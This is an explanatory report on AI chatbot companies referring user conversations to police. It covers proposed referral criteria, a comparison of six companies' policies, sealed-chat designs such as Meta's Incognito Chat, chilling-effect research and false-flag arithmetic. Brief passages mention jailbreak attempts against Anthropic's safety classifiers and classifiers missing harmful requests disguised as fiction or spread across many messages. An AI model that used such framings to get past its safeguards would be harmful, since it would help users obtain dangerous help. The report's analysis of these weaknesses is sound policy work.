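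The warehouse worker sent the message about his supervisor and was its main subject, though the supervisor was a subject too. Only software received it, and the purpose was to write a reply. Scanning changes the purpose, human review and a referral add recipients, and a prosecution changes the purpose again. Each step can look small next to the one before, so Cheon and colleagues compare every step with the original conversation.

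The theory works best where people already agree on the norms, as they mostly do for doctors. People don't yet agree on norms for chatbots, so the researchers chose a baseline: a provider must justify any use of a conversation beyond generating a reply. They accept scanning and human review to prevent abuse if the company publishes the scope and standards, and they set the strictest conditions on disclosure to the police. Someone who thinks chatbot users should expect monitoring, as on social media, would choose a different baseline and probably arrive at looser conditions.

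Cheon and colleagues borrow mainly from the rules for counselling and private messages, because chatbot users aren't writing for an audience and may be looking for help. Social media companies, like chatbot companies, store and monitor what people write, but posts are meant for others to read. Counselling is closer in that people confide dangerous thoughts there, although a chatbot company has no professional duty of confidentiality. Private emails also sit on a company's servers, but they go to another person.

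### The eight criteria

Each condition has one of three strengths. If a *required* condition isn't met, no referral is justified. If a *presumptive* condition isn't met, a referral is justified only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. A *recommended* condition isn't necessary, but meeting it gives the user more protection.

To set these strengths, the researchers compared three sets of US rules on breaking a confidence to prevent harm: the federal health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act, and California's rules for psychotherapists. They use all three as analogies and don't argue that the rules bind AI companies.

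| Criterion | Strength | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The risk is of serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | All three sets of rules |
| 2. The harm is about to happen | Presumptive | All three, in some form |
| 3. It is clear which person, place or group is at risk | Presumptive | California's rules only |
| 4. A human reviews the case, the decision rests on facts in the conversation, and the company has published which facts count | Required | All three for a factual or good-faith judgment; the rest is the researchers' proposal |
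| 5. Only risks to others go to the police, and self-harm goes to crisis support | Recommended | The researchers' proposal |
| 6. The company publishes what types of information it hands over, and hands over only what is necessary | Required | HIPAA and the Stored Communications Act |
| 7. The state separately controls the use of the conversation to punish the user | Recommended (for the state) | Federal rules on addiction treatment records |
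| 8. Users know the criteria and procedures in advance, and hear about a referral once the danger has passed | Advance notice required, later notice recommended | HIPAA for advance notice; the researchers' proposal for later notice |

The researchers don't set the strength of each condition simply by how many of the three laws include it. All three include some form of imminence, but the researchers make it only presumptive, because an absolute rule would miss someone who is clearly preparing an attack but hasn't named a day. None of the three requires human review or a published list of deciding facts. The researchers require both, because they argue that software makes mistakes, an arrest is hard to undo, and users can't contest a decision if they don't know what it depends on. These are good reasons, but they come from fairness rather than the three laws, so the demand for published deciding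 facts, which is central to this view, has little direct support in existing US law.

The self-harm criterion is weaker because HIPAA allows a doctor to tell the police about a suicidal patient. The researchers still advise against it, partly because people who fear coercive intervention sometimes hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians. They may hide them from a chatbot for the same reason.

### What six companies have published

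Cheon and colleagues then examined 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, including privacy policies, terms of use and safety notices. They left out the seventh criterion, which only the state can meet, and split the eighth in two, which left eight points to judge. Three of the four researchers independently judged each company on every point. All three agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments (85%), and the majority view settled the rest.

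That agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The evaluators worked from the same guidelines, so, as they acknowledge, their agreement shows that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are sound. Some questions were also easy. For example, six of the 41 agreed judgments were that a company hadn't promised to tell users about a referral afterwards. The three evaluators agreed about only half the companies when judging whether a company limits the information it hands over.

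| Company | Published grounds for disclosure | Does it state that a human decides? | What it may hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others, with broader grounds in its privacy policy | Yes | Personal data, including information about use of the service |
| Meta | Seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and protecting its property | No | "Information" |
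| Microsoft | Emergencies involving death or serious injury, and crimes against the company, its staff or its customers | No | "Limited information", which can include content |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property, and reports at its sole discretion | No | Prompts, replies and actions, among other things |
| xAI | Protecting rights, property or anyone's personal safety | No | Prompts and replies |
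| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | No | "Personal information" |

None of the six companies published the specific facts that decide a referral or required that the target be identifiable. None promised to tell the user about a referral afterwards, though five say they normally notify users when a government requests their data. Google and Meta even promise delayed notice of some requests after an emergency ends. A user could therefore learn about a police request but never hear about a report the company made on its own initiative.

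The companies have shown that they can be more specific. Meta tells parents which conversations trigger an alert about a teenager, such as those that clearly refer to self-harm, and says a person checks every flagged chat before the alert goes out. OpenAI gives similar detail about alerts to trusted contacts. Cheon and colleagues argue that companies could describe police referrals just as precisely.

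Some of the judgments could reasonably have gone the other way. Microsoft got credit for limiting what it hands over based on a company-wide question-and-answer page, but nothing in its documents shows that the page covers Copilot. Anthropic's policy on government requests mentions "imminent physical harm or death", but the researchers excluded this language because they read it as applying only when a government has asked for data.

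The study also covers only what companies have published, and their practice may be better. Anthropic apparently had a person review the messages in the Florida case, for example, although its documents don't promise human review before a referral. Anthropic could therefore drop this step without breaking any published commitment.

### Which OpenAI document prevails

OpenAI does best in the comparison, but part of its lead depends on which of its documents sets the rule. Its April 2026 safety notice sets the "imminent and credible" threshold, but its privacy policy, updated in September, reserves the right to share personal data with governments for other reasons. These include protecting its property and dealing with anything it decides, "in our sole discretion", breaks its terms.

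Cheon and colleagues gave priority to documents that deal specifically with referrals. Under that approach, OpenAI is the only one of the six companies that limits referrals to physical danger, and the only one that limits them to imminent danger. If the general privacy policies take priority instead, none of the six has either limit.

The evaluators used the second reading in their first round. They then changed the rule and redid the seven judgments it affected, three for OpenAI and four for Microsoft. They disclose the change, but it means the study's most favourable findings about OpenAI come from a choice they made after the first round. OpenAI keeps some of its lead on either reading, because it alone describes the steps from flag to referral, says that people make the decision, and excludes self-harm cases.

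OpenAI could settle the matter by adding a sentence to its privacy policy saying that referrals of conversations follow the safety notice. Until it does, a user who relied on the notice would have to explain why the newer, broader policy didn't override it.

### Two invented conversations

A man discovers that his brother has emptied their late mother's bank account. He writes to a chatbot for twenty minutes, and one of his messages is "I want to kill him." Then he asks how to contest the handling of an estate. The message is about killing, and the brother is easy to identify. But the man mentions no weapon, time or preparation, and a person who read the whole conversation would probably take it as anger. Under the eight criteria, the company shouldn't refer him, though it could point him to counselling if he seemed to need it. Anthropic's published terms, by contrast, don't rule out a report.

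Over three weeks, another man writes that he has bought a rifle, then ammunition, because "people are going to get what they deserve." He never says who or when. The possible harm is serious, but the company can't confirm that it is imminent or identify a target. Cheon and colleagues would permit a referral here under a narrow exception. The conversation must concretely show the means and the preparations, and a human must confirm that the user intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. Buying a rifle wouldn't be enough without the intent, because otherwise the exception would also cover hunters who ask a chatbot about ammunition.

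The criteria require a company to publish the deciding facts, and none of the six has. Taken literally, the criteria would therefore rule out every referral today, even of a user who wrote that he was about to stab a particular person. The researchers clearly don't intend this, because they would refer a user who threatened to attack someone that night with a knife he already had. It makes more sense to treat publication as something a company owes all its users, and to judge each referral by the other conditions.

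### What the police should receive

If a company refers the man with the rifle to the police, Cheon and colleagues say it should send only the relevant excerpts and the details needed to identify him. The police would need legal process for anything more. Without this limit, OpenAI could volunteer months of conversation that it would have refused to give the police unless they had a warrant.

Companies can also leave out too much of a chat. In the Brazilian farmer's case, his lawyer argues that ChatGPT's replies were missing. A violent line may read differently next to the question that prompted it, so the "necessary" part of a chat has to include enough context for an officer to judge what the user meant.

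Some conversations contain more than one kind of risk. If a user writes that he will kill his family and then himself, the company would assess the threat to his family under the referral criteria. It would send the police the part about the family and direct the user to crisis support for the suicide risk.

### A court check before punishment

A company may be right to refer a conversation to stop an attack, but that doesn't mean the state should punish someone for what they wrote. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge over her messages to Claude. Cheon and colleagues propose that a judge should separately review a case like this before the state punishes the user for the referred conversation itself.

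The judge could ask whether the referral met the first four criteria, and whether the user had done anything beyond writing, such as preparing an attack. In the Florida case, a judge would probably want to know whether the woman had the new gun she wrote about. If prosecutors wanted to use a chat as evidence of a different crime, such as a robbery, they would follow the ordinary rules.

The proposed check is based on a federal law that bars anyone from using records of drug or alcohol treatment against the patient in criminal proceedings without a court order or the patient's consent. The researchers admit that the analogy is loose, because chatbot users aren't usually in treatment. Companies can't create this check themselves, so legislatures would have to enact it.

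### Proposals from other writers

Some of the same limits appear in earlier work on a much graver danger. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025) considers laws that would make AI companies monitor for catastrophic misuse, such as designing a deadly virus or attacking critical infrastructure. It draws on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which makes US banks keep certain records and report some transactions. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records.

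Chats can reveal far more than bank records, so de Mello Barreto suggests stronger safeguards for them:

- software would scan only for dangers that the law had defined in advance
- companies could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk
- companies would delete the data after a set period, unless a warrant preserved it
- police could use it only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across another offence
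- independent boards would check that the monitoring did not gradually expand
- users could sue over improper access or sharing

The limit on police use is stricter than the court check, which would still let prosecutors use a referred chat as evidence of other crimes. The first safeguard would be hard to apply to ordinary threats. A legislature can describe a request for help with a pathogen fairly precisely, but people express anger at a supervisor in many different ways, most of them harmless.

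De Mello Barreto also wants a central reporting system to warn other AI developers about dangerous users, because a banned user can move to another model. If a reviewer misjudged someone, one company's mistake could get that person banned from several services, which would make the deletion rule and the right to sue even more important.

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis argues that existing law needs targeted changes, not wholesale replacement, and that companies should combine better policies with technical designs that protect conversations. Christakis also objects that the public has almost no information about the criteria for referrals, how many referrals companies make, or how often those referrals are wrong. Publishing the criteria would address only the first problem, because outsiders would also need referral counts and error rates to check whether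 a company was following its own rules.

OpenAI's first six-monthly safety report, which will cover July to December 2026, may help a little. The company has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data". But Rijo points out that it hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful enough to share. So far, OpenAI has linked to two news stories to support its claim that referrals are disrupting violent plots.

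### Whether published rules help people evade them

A person planning an attack could read that buying a weapon counts towards a referral and avoid mentioning that they bought one. Similarly, some bank customers split up cash deposits to stay below the published reporting threshold.

Cheon and colleagues answer that companies should publish their criteria for referral, but not the detection algorithm. A company could say that it looks for concrete preparations without revealing which phrases its classifier detects. Preparations are also harder to disguise than the size of a deposit, because someone who hides them from a chatbot can't easily get its help with them. Careful planners already have reason to say little because the Florida arrest made the news. Publishing the criteria would probably help them only slightly more, though nobody has measured this.

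Rare referrals under published conditions would probably help other people speak more freely. After Edward Snowden revealed US government surveillance in 2013, views of Wikipedia articles on privacy-sensitive subjects fell, and so did searches for terms that people thought might attract official attention. Cheon and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about referrals has a similar effect on chatbot users, but they acknowledge that this evidence concerns governments, not AI companies. Clear rules might reassure the man who was furious with his brother, but they might also make him realise for the first time that a stranger could read what he wrote.

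### Attacks without a date

An imminence test can miss people who plan slowly, and the researchers acknowledge this drawback. They would handle most non-imminent cases with warnings, account restrictions and referrals to counselling. They concede that a determined person can carry on elsewhere after a ban, so they allow the exception for concrete preparations.

OpenAI responded to the same problem by making its criteria more flexible. Cheon and colleagues worry that the company could then report people for what they might do, when their conversations show no plan. Their own exception is easier for users to understand in advance, but it helps only if the user writes about the preparations. The Tumbler Ridge account might not have qualified, since OpenAI said it found no credible and imminent planning there. Anyone who thinks the company should have called the police about that account probably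 needs a looser test, which would also send officers to more people who were only writing.

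## The case for conversations that companies cannot read or hand over

Even if a company writes careful rules for contacting the police, it still holds a readable copy of the warehouse worker's message. In the second part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis describes four ways it can get out: the company reports it, the state demands it, an opponent in a lawsuit obtains it, or a hacker steals it. Limits on police referrals address only the first. People who want unreadable conversations would address all four by never letting the company have a readable copy.

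### Objections to monitoring

Civil liberties groups start from how much a chat log reveals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, calls such logs "tempting targets for law enforcement" in a piece that Briefly reposted as *AI Chatbot Companies Should Protect Your Conversations From Bulk Surveillance*. The group wants AI companies to insist on a warrant. This is a more modest demand than asking them to make chats unreadable, because a company that insists on warrants must still hand over the text when police get one and can still volunteer a chat without one.

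Many users learned only in August 2025 that OpenAI might report them to the police. Al-Sibai collected their objections in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Some objected that armed officers with little training in calming people down can make a mental health crisis worse. Others expected the monitoring to expand under government pressure. A public defender pointed out that criminal lawyers often write about crimes, so they could hardly use a tool that might report them. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would handle "swatters", who could make threats in someone else's name to get that person's home raided. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free speech group, put some of the blame on OpenAI's critics, arguing that closer monitoring was the predictable result of their suing the company over what unwell users did.

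The cryptographers' best-known argument is about Apple's 2021 plan to check photos on users' devices against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud. Fourteen security researchers, including Hal Abelson, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, opposed the plan in *Bugs in Our Pockets*, which Cheon and colleagues cite for its warning about security and privacy risks. Whoever controls the list can add other material to it, and users can't inspect it. The scanner also gives attackers a new target on every phone, while determined criminals find ways around it. Apple later dropped the plan. The same argument applies to sealed chats, because scanning on the phone would be the obvious way to bring back police referrals once a company could no longer read the chats on its servers.

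### A legal privilege for AI conversations

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked for legal protection for conversations with AI. In posts from June 2025, quoted in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion* (White, 2025), he suggested that society might need "AI privilege" and that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor". Soon afterwards he called it "very screwed up" that a court could make OpenAI produce a user's most sensitive chats in a lawsuit, Quartz reported.

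A legal privilege lets someone keep certain confidential communications out of evidence. In 1996, the US Supreme Court recognised one for psychotherapy in federal cases, reasoning that therapy works only if patients can speak freely. US law has no such privilege for a chatbot company's records. If lawmakers created one, it would help users in lawsuits and prosecutions, but OpenAI's staff could still read the chats and a hacker could still steal them. The company could probably still report threats, as therapists can in most states.

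Al-Sibai found Altman's remarks hard to reconcile with OpenAI's referrals to the police. The two conflict less than they seem to if Altman wants only a privilege like the one for therapy, with the same exceptions. He also has a business interest, because a privilege would spare OpenAI some demands for users' data. White objects that a chatbot is just code running in a data centre. That is a good reason not to treat it as a doctor, who has training and enforceable professional duties, but a weaker reason to leave the user unprotected, because her account of her illness is equally private whether a person or a program replies.

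### How a sealed chat works

Encryption can protect a conversation without a new law. When two people exchange end-to-end encrypted messages, only their phones hold the keys. Conversations with a chatbot are harder to protect this way, because the model has to work on readable text and large models need more computing power than a phone has. A computer at the company's end therefore has to decrypt the message.

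Meta launched Incognito Chat, a mode for its Meta AI chatbot, on 13 May 2026 for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. According to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, nobody can read these conversations, including Meta. The mode relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area inside a server. The server's chips are designed to stop its other software and its administrators from seeing inside that area.

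If the warehouse worker typed his message about his supervisor into Incognito Chat, the process would run roughly as follows, based on Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, and Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*:

1. His phone obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of the app without revealing whose.
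2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, runs. The relay sees his network address but can't read the request. Meta receives the encrypted request without the address.
3. Meta's system picks a sealed server without knowing who he is. This makes it hard for an attacker to steer one person's chats to a machine they have tampered with.
4. The server's hardware produces a signed report on the software it is running, a step called attestation. The phone checks the report against a public log hosted by Cloudflare and sends nothing if they don't match.
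5. The phone encrypts the message with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed area hold.
6. Software in the sealed area decrypts the message, the model writes a reply, and the reply is in encrypted form again before it leaves.
7. The system clears the text from memory and writes nothing to disk.

No copy of the message reaches a review queue, and if the police bring a warrant the next day, Meta has no text to give them.

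Users give up some convenience for this privacy. Closing the app or locking the phone ends the session, and the chatbot then forgets everything. The mode also handles only text.

### What users still have to trust

Christakis and Swire describe the system as the closest available equivalent to end-to-end encryption, though not the same. Users no longer have to trust every employee who might open a file, but they do have to trust the chip makers and the code in the sealed area, and trust Meta and the relay company not to combine what they know.

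Outside auditors have found serious faults. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a twelve-week review, eight of them high severity. One was that the phone couldn't verify that an attestation report was recent. According to Christakis and Swire, Meta fixed all eight high-severity issues before putting the system into production. NCC Group (2025) spent 115 person-days examining the feature that summarises WhatsApp messages. Both reviews date from August 2025, nine months before Incognito Chat, so they are good evidence about the underlying system but not about everything Meta has since built on it.

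Some weaknesses remain in the hardware. Meta acknowledges that the memory on its Nvidia processors isn't encrypted, and neither are the links between those processors when a model needs several of them. To protect the links, it relies partly on their speed and on the lack of commercial equipment for tapping them. An attack would require physical access to the machines, and Meta has the easiest access. This would be far more trouble than opening a file, so it seems an unlikely way to check on an angry warehouse worker, but a government that badly wanted one group's conversations might consider it.

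Web search is a more ordinary way for information to leak. If the worker asks about employment lawyers in his town, the model may send a search query out of the sealed area in plain text, through Meta's ordinary systems, to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each prompt to five queries, doesn't attach the user's identity, and lets users see the queries or turn search off. But a query that names his employer and supervisor could still identify him.

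Outsiders have also questioned the public log that phones check. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of it and found that 30 had never moved past their first entry and the other 10 had not been started, according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026). This suggests that the means of checking Meta's promise wasn't fully working when Meta made it, though it doesn't show that Meta could read any chats.

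### What software can still detect

Text is readable inside the sealed area, so software there can check it. The model can refuse a request for bomb-making instructions, and separate classifiers can block the reply if it doesn't. For suicide and self-harm, models generally point users to support. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said the chatbot will steer users towards helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop responding (Chan, 2026, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*).

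None of these checks alerts anyone. Meta designed the system so that its staff can't infer a classifier's verdict from the size of the traffic inside the system. A reviewer at Meta sees a conversation only if the user reports it. The checks will miss what classifiers miss elsewhere, such as real intentions presented as fiction or a harmful request built up over many messages. Meta will find it harder to learn from those misses because it has no flagged chats to study.

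Another company could build a sealed area that sends alerts out. Christakis's proposal, Sealed Mode, would allow this. The first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* describes it as a clearly labelled option for sensitive subjects, such as "Health & Wellbeing", where the chatbot would decline unrelated requests. Automated checks could look for a few severe dangers, such as an imminent threat of self-harm. In exceptional cases, a person could read the conversation under set criteria, with a record kept for auditors.

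| | ChatGPT temporary chat | Christakis's Sealed Mode | Meta's Incognito Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can staff read it? | Yes | Only in exceptional cases | Only if the user reports it |
| How long does the provider keep it? | Up to 30 days | Briefly, for security and abuse checks | Not after the session |
| Does the chatbot remember the user? | No | Only through an optional health profile that the user can delete | No |
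| Can the provider find a dangerous user? | Yes | Sometimes | No |

Sealed Mode gives up some secrecy for a chance to intervene. Users would have to trust the company to keep its exceptions narrow, and Cheon and colleagues ask for something similar from companies that can read everything. Sending out only a danger category, as OpenAI plans to do for some business customers, would reveal less, but the police can't do much with a category without a name or any text. Meta's anonymous routing makes even the name hard to recover.

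### Attacks and abuse that nobody sees

Critics of sealed chats can point to Tumbler Ridge. If the teenager there had used a sealed chatbot, the software might have refused her requests, but nobody at the company would have had reason to discuss calling the police. People who think OpenAI should have called the police will find it hard to accept a design that rules that out.

Christakis and Swire reply that police have more information than ever from other sources, including location records, cloud backups, facial recognition and data about who contacts whom. They add that weakening encryption for one government also creates an opening for other governments and for criminals. They see the central question as whether the benefit to investigators justifies the harm to the overwhelming majority of users, who are of no interest to the police.

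The argument that police have other sources of evidence works better for investigations than for prevention. Location records help once officers have a suspect, but a conversation with a chatbot may be the only sign of danger before an attack. The argument from proportion is stronger, but it depends on how often referrals prevent violence, and no company has published evidence on that. A dangerous person can also choose a service whose operator cannot read conversations, so sealing one popular chatbot would make monitoring by its competitors less effective too.

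How much private chat hinders the detection of child sexual abuse material depends largely on whether the chatbot accepts images. Users can't upload or generate pictures in Meta's Incognito Chat, so the usual fingerprint matching has nothing to check. If Meta adds images, much more detection will be lost. Text can matter too, such as when a man asks how to win a child's trust. The model may refuse him, but the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children will never hear about it. US law permits this because it doesn't require providers to look for abuse.

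Meta, however, ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages on 8 May 2026, five days before it launched Incognito Chat. The company said few people had used the encryption option. Some outside analysts suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups, which had argued that encrypting Instagram messages would hide abuse. Strangers can meet children on Instagram, so there is a reasonable case for treating it differently from a chatbot that only answers its user.

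Incognito Chats raise a further problem because Meta's own model writes half the conversation, whereas Meta only carries the words of two people planning a crime on WhatsApp. If the model encourages someone to hurt himself, nobody at Meta will know, and his family may have no transcript to show a court. The Tumbler Ridge families are relying on that kind of record.

Making conversations unreadable to the company also protects the company, because many claims against chatbot providers depend on what the provider knew, and closer monitoring creates more evidence that it knew. Christakis and Swire expect plaintiffs to argue that a provider *should* have known, and suggest shifting accountability to the design stage, when the company decides what its model refuses and how sensitive its classifiers are. Independent testers could check those choices by posing as users, without reading anyone's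 real conversations. Their tests would show how the chatbot usually responds to a suicidal teenager, but not what it told a particular teenager.

### Whether monitoring silences people

Supporters of sealed chats argue that sealing them can also save lives, because people who fear being reported will keep quiet about problems that someone could have helped with. The evidence most often cited for this is about governments and doctors, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy.

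Jonathon Penney, a legal scholar, studied views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. After the Snowden disclosures in June 2013, monthly views fell by 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation, and a rising trend turned into a falling one. The articles he used for comparison didn't show the same drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker asked people to rate how likely each of 282 search terms was to get them into trouble, then used Google's data on searches for those terms in eleven countries. Searches for the terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by a few per cent after the disclosures.

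Both studies measured what people did, which is better than asking them whether they felt watched. But they compared periods before and after a worldwide news story, so other events could explain part of the change. Reading about al-Qaeda is also very different from telling a chatbot that you want to die. People may stop reading out of mild unease, while someone in distress may not be thinking about surveillance at all.

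Research on patients is closer in subject. Julie Richards and colleagues interviewed 26 adults who had attempted suicide within 60 days of a medical visit at which they had reported no suicidal thoughts. Some had no such thoughts at the time, but others hid them because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over their lives. The interviews give believable reasons for silence but can't show how common it is. The comparison with chatbots is also limited because doctors can start the process of committing someone to hospital, which a chatbot can't do directly. But Cheon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Mason Marks's warning that automated suicide detection on social media can lead to confrontations with police or unnecessary hospital stays. If chatbot users come to expect such outcomes, the comparison with doctors becomes stronger.

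There is less direct evidence on chatbot users, and some of it suggests the opposite. The first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* says that uncertainty about confidentiality makes users censor themselves, but the research it cites mostly shows people disclosing a lot. Several studies found that people tell chatbots intimate things at least as readily as they tell other people, partly because chatbots seem anonymous and don't judge them. In research by Julia Ive and colleagues, first released in 2024 and revised in 2025, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Even people who say they are worried don't consistently protect themselves.

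Monitoring may still silence people despite these findings. If users talk freely because they think they are anonymous, some will presumably stop when they learn that they aren't. But monitoring may have silenced few people so far, because most didn't know about it. Clearer notices, which Cheon and colleagues consider essential, could silence more. According to Cheon and colleagues, a 2025 study by Tran and colleagues found that chatbot users' acceptance of disclosure to third parties depended on conditions such as informed consent and the removal of identifying details. A police referral usually lacks both. But the study measured what users find acceptable, not whether they hold back in conversations.

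Public anger isn't a good measure either. ChatGPT has stayed popular despite the reaction to OpenAI's referrals, but user totals would still include a frightened teenager who asks about recipes and no longer mentions suicide.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test the claim by randomly assigning adults who already discuss personal problems with a chatbot to one of three versions of the same service. The first would show a notice that staff may read flagged chats and report serious threats to the police, the second a notice that nobody else can read the conversation, and the third an ordinary privacy policy. Each notice would have to be true, so the versions would need to process chats differently.

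The experimenters couldn't read the sealed chats, but software in the sealed area could count how often users raised suicide, abuse or violent thoughts and release only a total for each group. Participants could then report in an anonymous survey what they had decided not to type. If 10% of users would normally mention suicidal thoughts, the experiment would need about 3,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall to 8%.

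Even that many participants would probably include nobody about to commit a mass shooting, so the experiment couldn't measure how many attacks sealed chats would let through. But researchers could follow participants for several months to find out whether they got help. This matters because someone who tells a sealed chatbot everything and then never speaks to a doctor or a friend may be no safer for having been candid.

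## How often flags are wrong

The disagreement over whether to make more or fewer referrals is partly about precision, the share of flagged people who are dangerous. Precision depends on how good the software is and how rare the danger is. If almost nobody is planning an attack, even an excellent detector will mostly flag people who aren't planning one.

### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI has, and 1,200 of them are planning serious violence. Suppose its detector flags 99% of those 1,200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Every figure here except the number of users is hypothetical.

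The detector flags 1,188 of the 1,200 dangerous users. It also flags 0.1% of the roughly 1.2 billion harmless users, which is about 1.2 million people, so only about one flag in 1,000 is correct.

The general formula is

precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where *b* is the base rate (the share of users who are dangerous), *s* is the share of them that the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags. When *b* is as small as one in a million, improving *s* from 99% to 100% barely matters. Halving *f* roughly doubles the precision.

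The example now adds two human stages. Reviewers forward 95% of the dangerous users they see and wrongly forward 1% of the harmless ones. Investigators then forward 90% of the dangerous users who reach them and 1% of the harmless ones.

| Stage | Dangerous users left | Harmless users left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 1,188 | 1,200,000 | 0.1% |
| After human review | 1,129 | 12,000 | 9% |
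| After investigation | 1,016 | 120 | 89% |

The police would get about 1,136 reports, and nearly nine in ten would be right. The process would miss 184 dangerous people. This is a strong argument for human review, but it assumes that each stage makes its mistakes independently of the one before.

That assumption is doubtful. The harmless users who reach the investigators aren't typical, because the software and a human reviewer have both already wrongly flagged their chats. A realistic first-person story about a school shooting that misled the reviewer could mislead the investigator too, especially if the investigator has seen the reviewer's note calling it a threat.

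If the investigators repeat all of the reviewers' mistakes, 12,000 harmless people stay in the process and precision falls from 89% to about 8%. If the reviewers had also repeated all of the software's mistakes, precision would be below 0.1%. Even if the investigators repeat only one in ten of the reviewers' mistakes, precision drops to about 44%. An extra stage therefore helps most when it brings in new information, such as whether the user owns a weapon, and much less when another person reads the same text.

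Precision also depends on what the company is looking for. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be 1.8 million people out of 1.2 billion. If a detector had the same error rates as the one above, about 60% of its flags would be correct before any human review. So a company could truthfully report good precision for its flags overall even if nearly all its violence flags were wrong.

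The example counts each user once, but software usually checks conversations or messages. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, someone who has 20 conversations in a week has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag. If 1.2 billion people each had that many, about 24 million of them would be wrongly flagged that week.

### OpenAI's 200 referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about one for every six million weekly users. It didn't report their outcomes and, as Rijo points out, didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from.

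Without data on outcomes, the figure is compatible with almost any precision. Of 200 referrals, about 22 would be mistakes at 89% precision and about 182 at 9%.

OpenAI links to two news stories as evidence of success. One is about the Brazilian farmer, who denies guilt, and the other is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. A referral may well have helped in both cases, but OpenAI chose them, so we can't use them to judge the other referrals.

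The low total is slightly reassuring because it shows that OpenAI isn't sending the police thousands of angry messages a week, but it doesn't show that the company reports the right people. It could mean that very few users are dangerous, that OpenAI reports only the clearest cases, or that it misses most of the dangerous users.

### Software error rates

Anthropic has published both kinds of error rate for one type of safety classifier, meant to stop people from tricking Claude into helping with things like chemical weapons. In tests it reported in early 2025, the classifiers cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

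The hypothetical 0.1% above lies between those two figures, so it isn't unreasonable. But Anthropic's classifiers have an easier task, because a request for a nerve agent recipe is dangerous for what it asks, while the warehouse worker's message is dangerous only if he means it, which can't be judged from the words alone. A mistaken refusal also harms the user much less than a mistaken report to the police.

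OpenAI says it works to train ChatGPT to distinguish dangerous talk of violence from harmless talk. This describes the company's goal but not how often the model achieves it.

Research on threats in schools gives some idea of how people do at this task when they can ask questions. In a Virginia field trial published in 2004 by the psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues, trained school teams assessed 188 threats that students had made and someone had thought worth reporting. The teams judged 70% of them to be "transient", meaning jokes or flashes of anger that an explanation or an apology could resolve.

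The school teams could talk to the student and to witnesses, which an AI company's reviewers normally can't do. The reviewers could instead read months of the user's other chats. That helps if he has written about preparations, but not if he has simply been unhappy for months.

### Alerts from school software

Schools have used automated monitoring for longer than AI companies have been referring users to the police, and public records laws have forced the release of some results. Gaggle, one of the most common products, scans emails, documents, chats and images for signs of self-harm, violence or bullying. It covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 US districts, according to *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026).

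The best figures come from Lawrence, Kansas, where the Associated Press analysed records it requested from the school district. Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials considered almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). One student said the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health".

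A precision of just over a third is far higher than one in 1,000, partly because unhappiness and bullying are common among teenagers, while planned attacks are very rare among chatbot users. The Lawrence figure also covers every kind of alert, and an incident counts as genuine if staff thought it was worth any attention. Precision for violence alone could be much lower.

The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts, so at least some of the errors were avoidable. It has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, ManagedMethods, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote*. School officials have defended the monitoring and say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

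A false flag can be hard to disprove. In one of the false alarms, Gaggle suspected nudity in a photography class's work, and the photos automatically disappeared from the students' online drives. When the school called the students in, some could show that the pictures were innocent, but only because they had kept copies on their own devices. A ChatGPT user who has deleted a story, or lost access to it through a ban, may have no copy to show.

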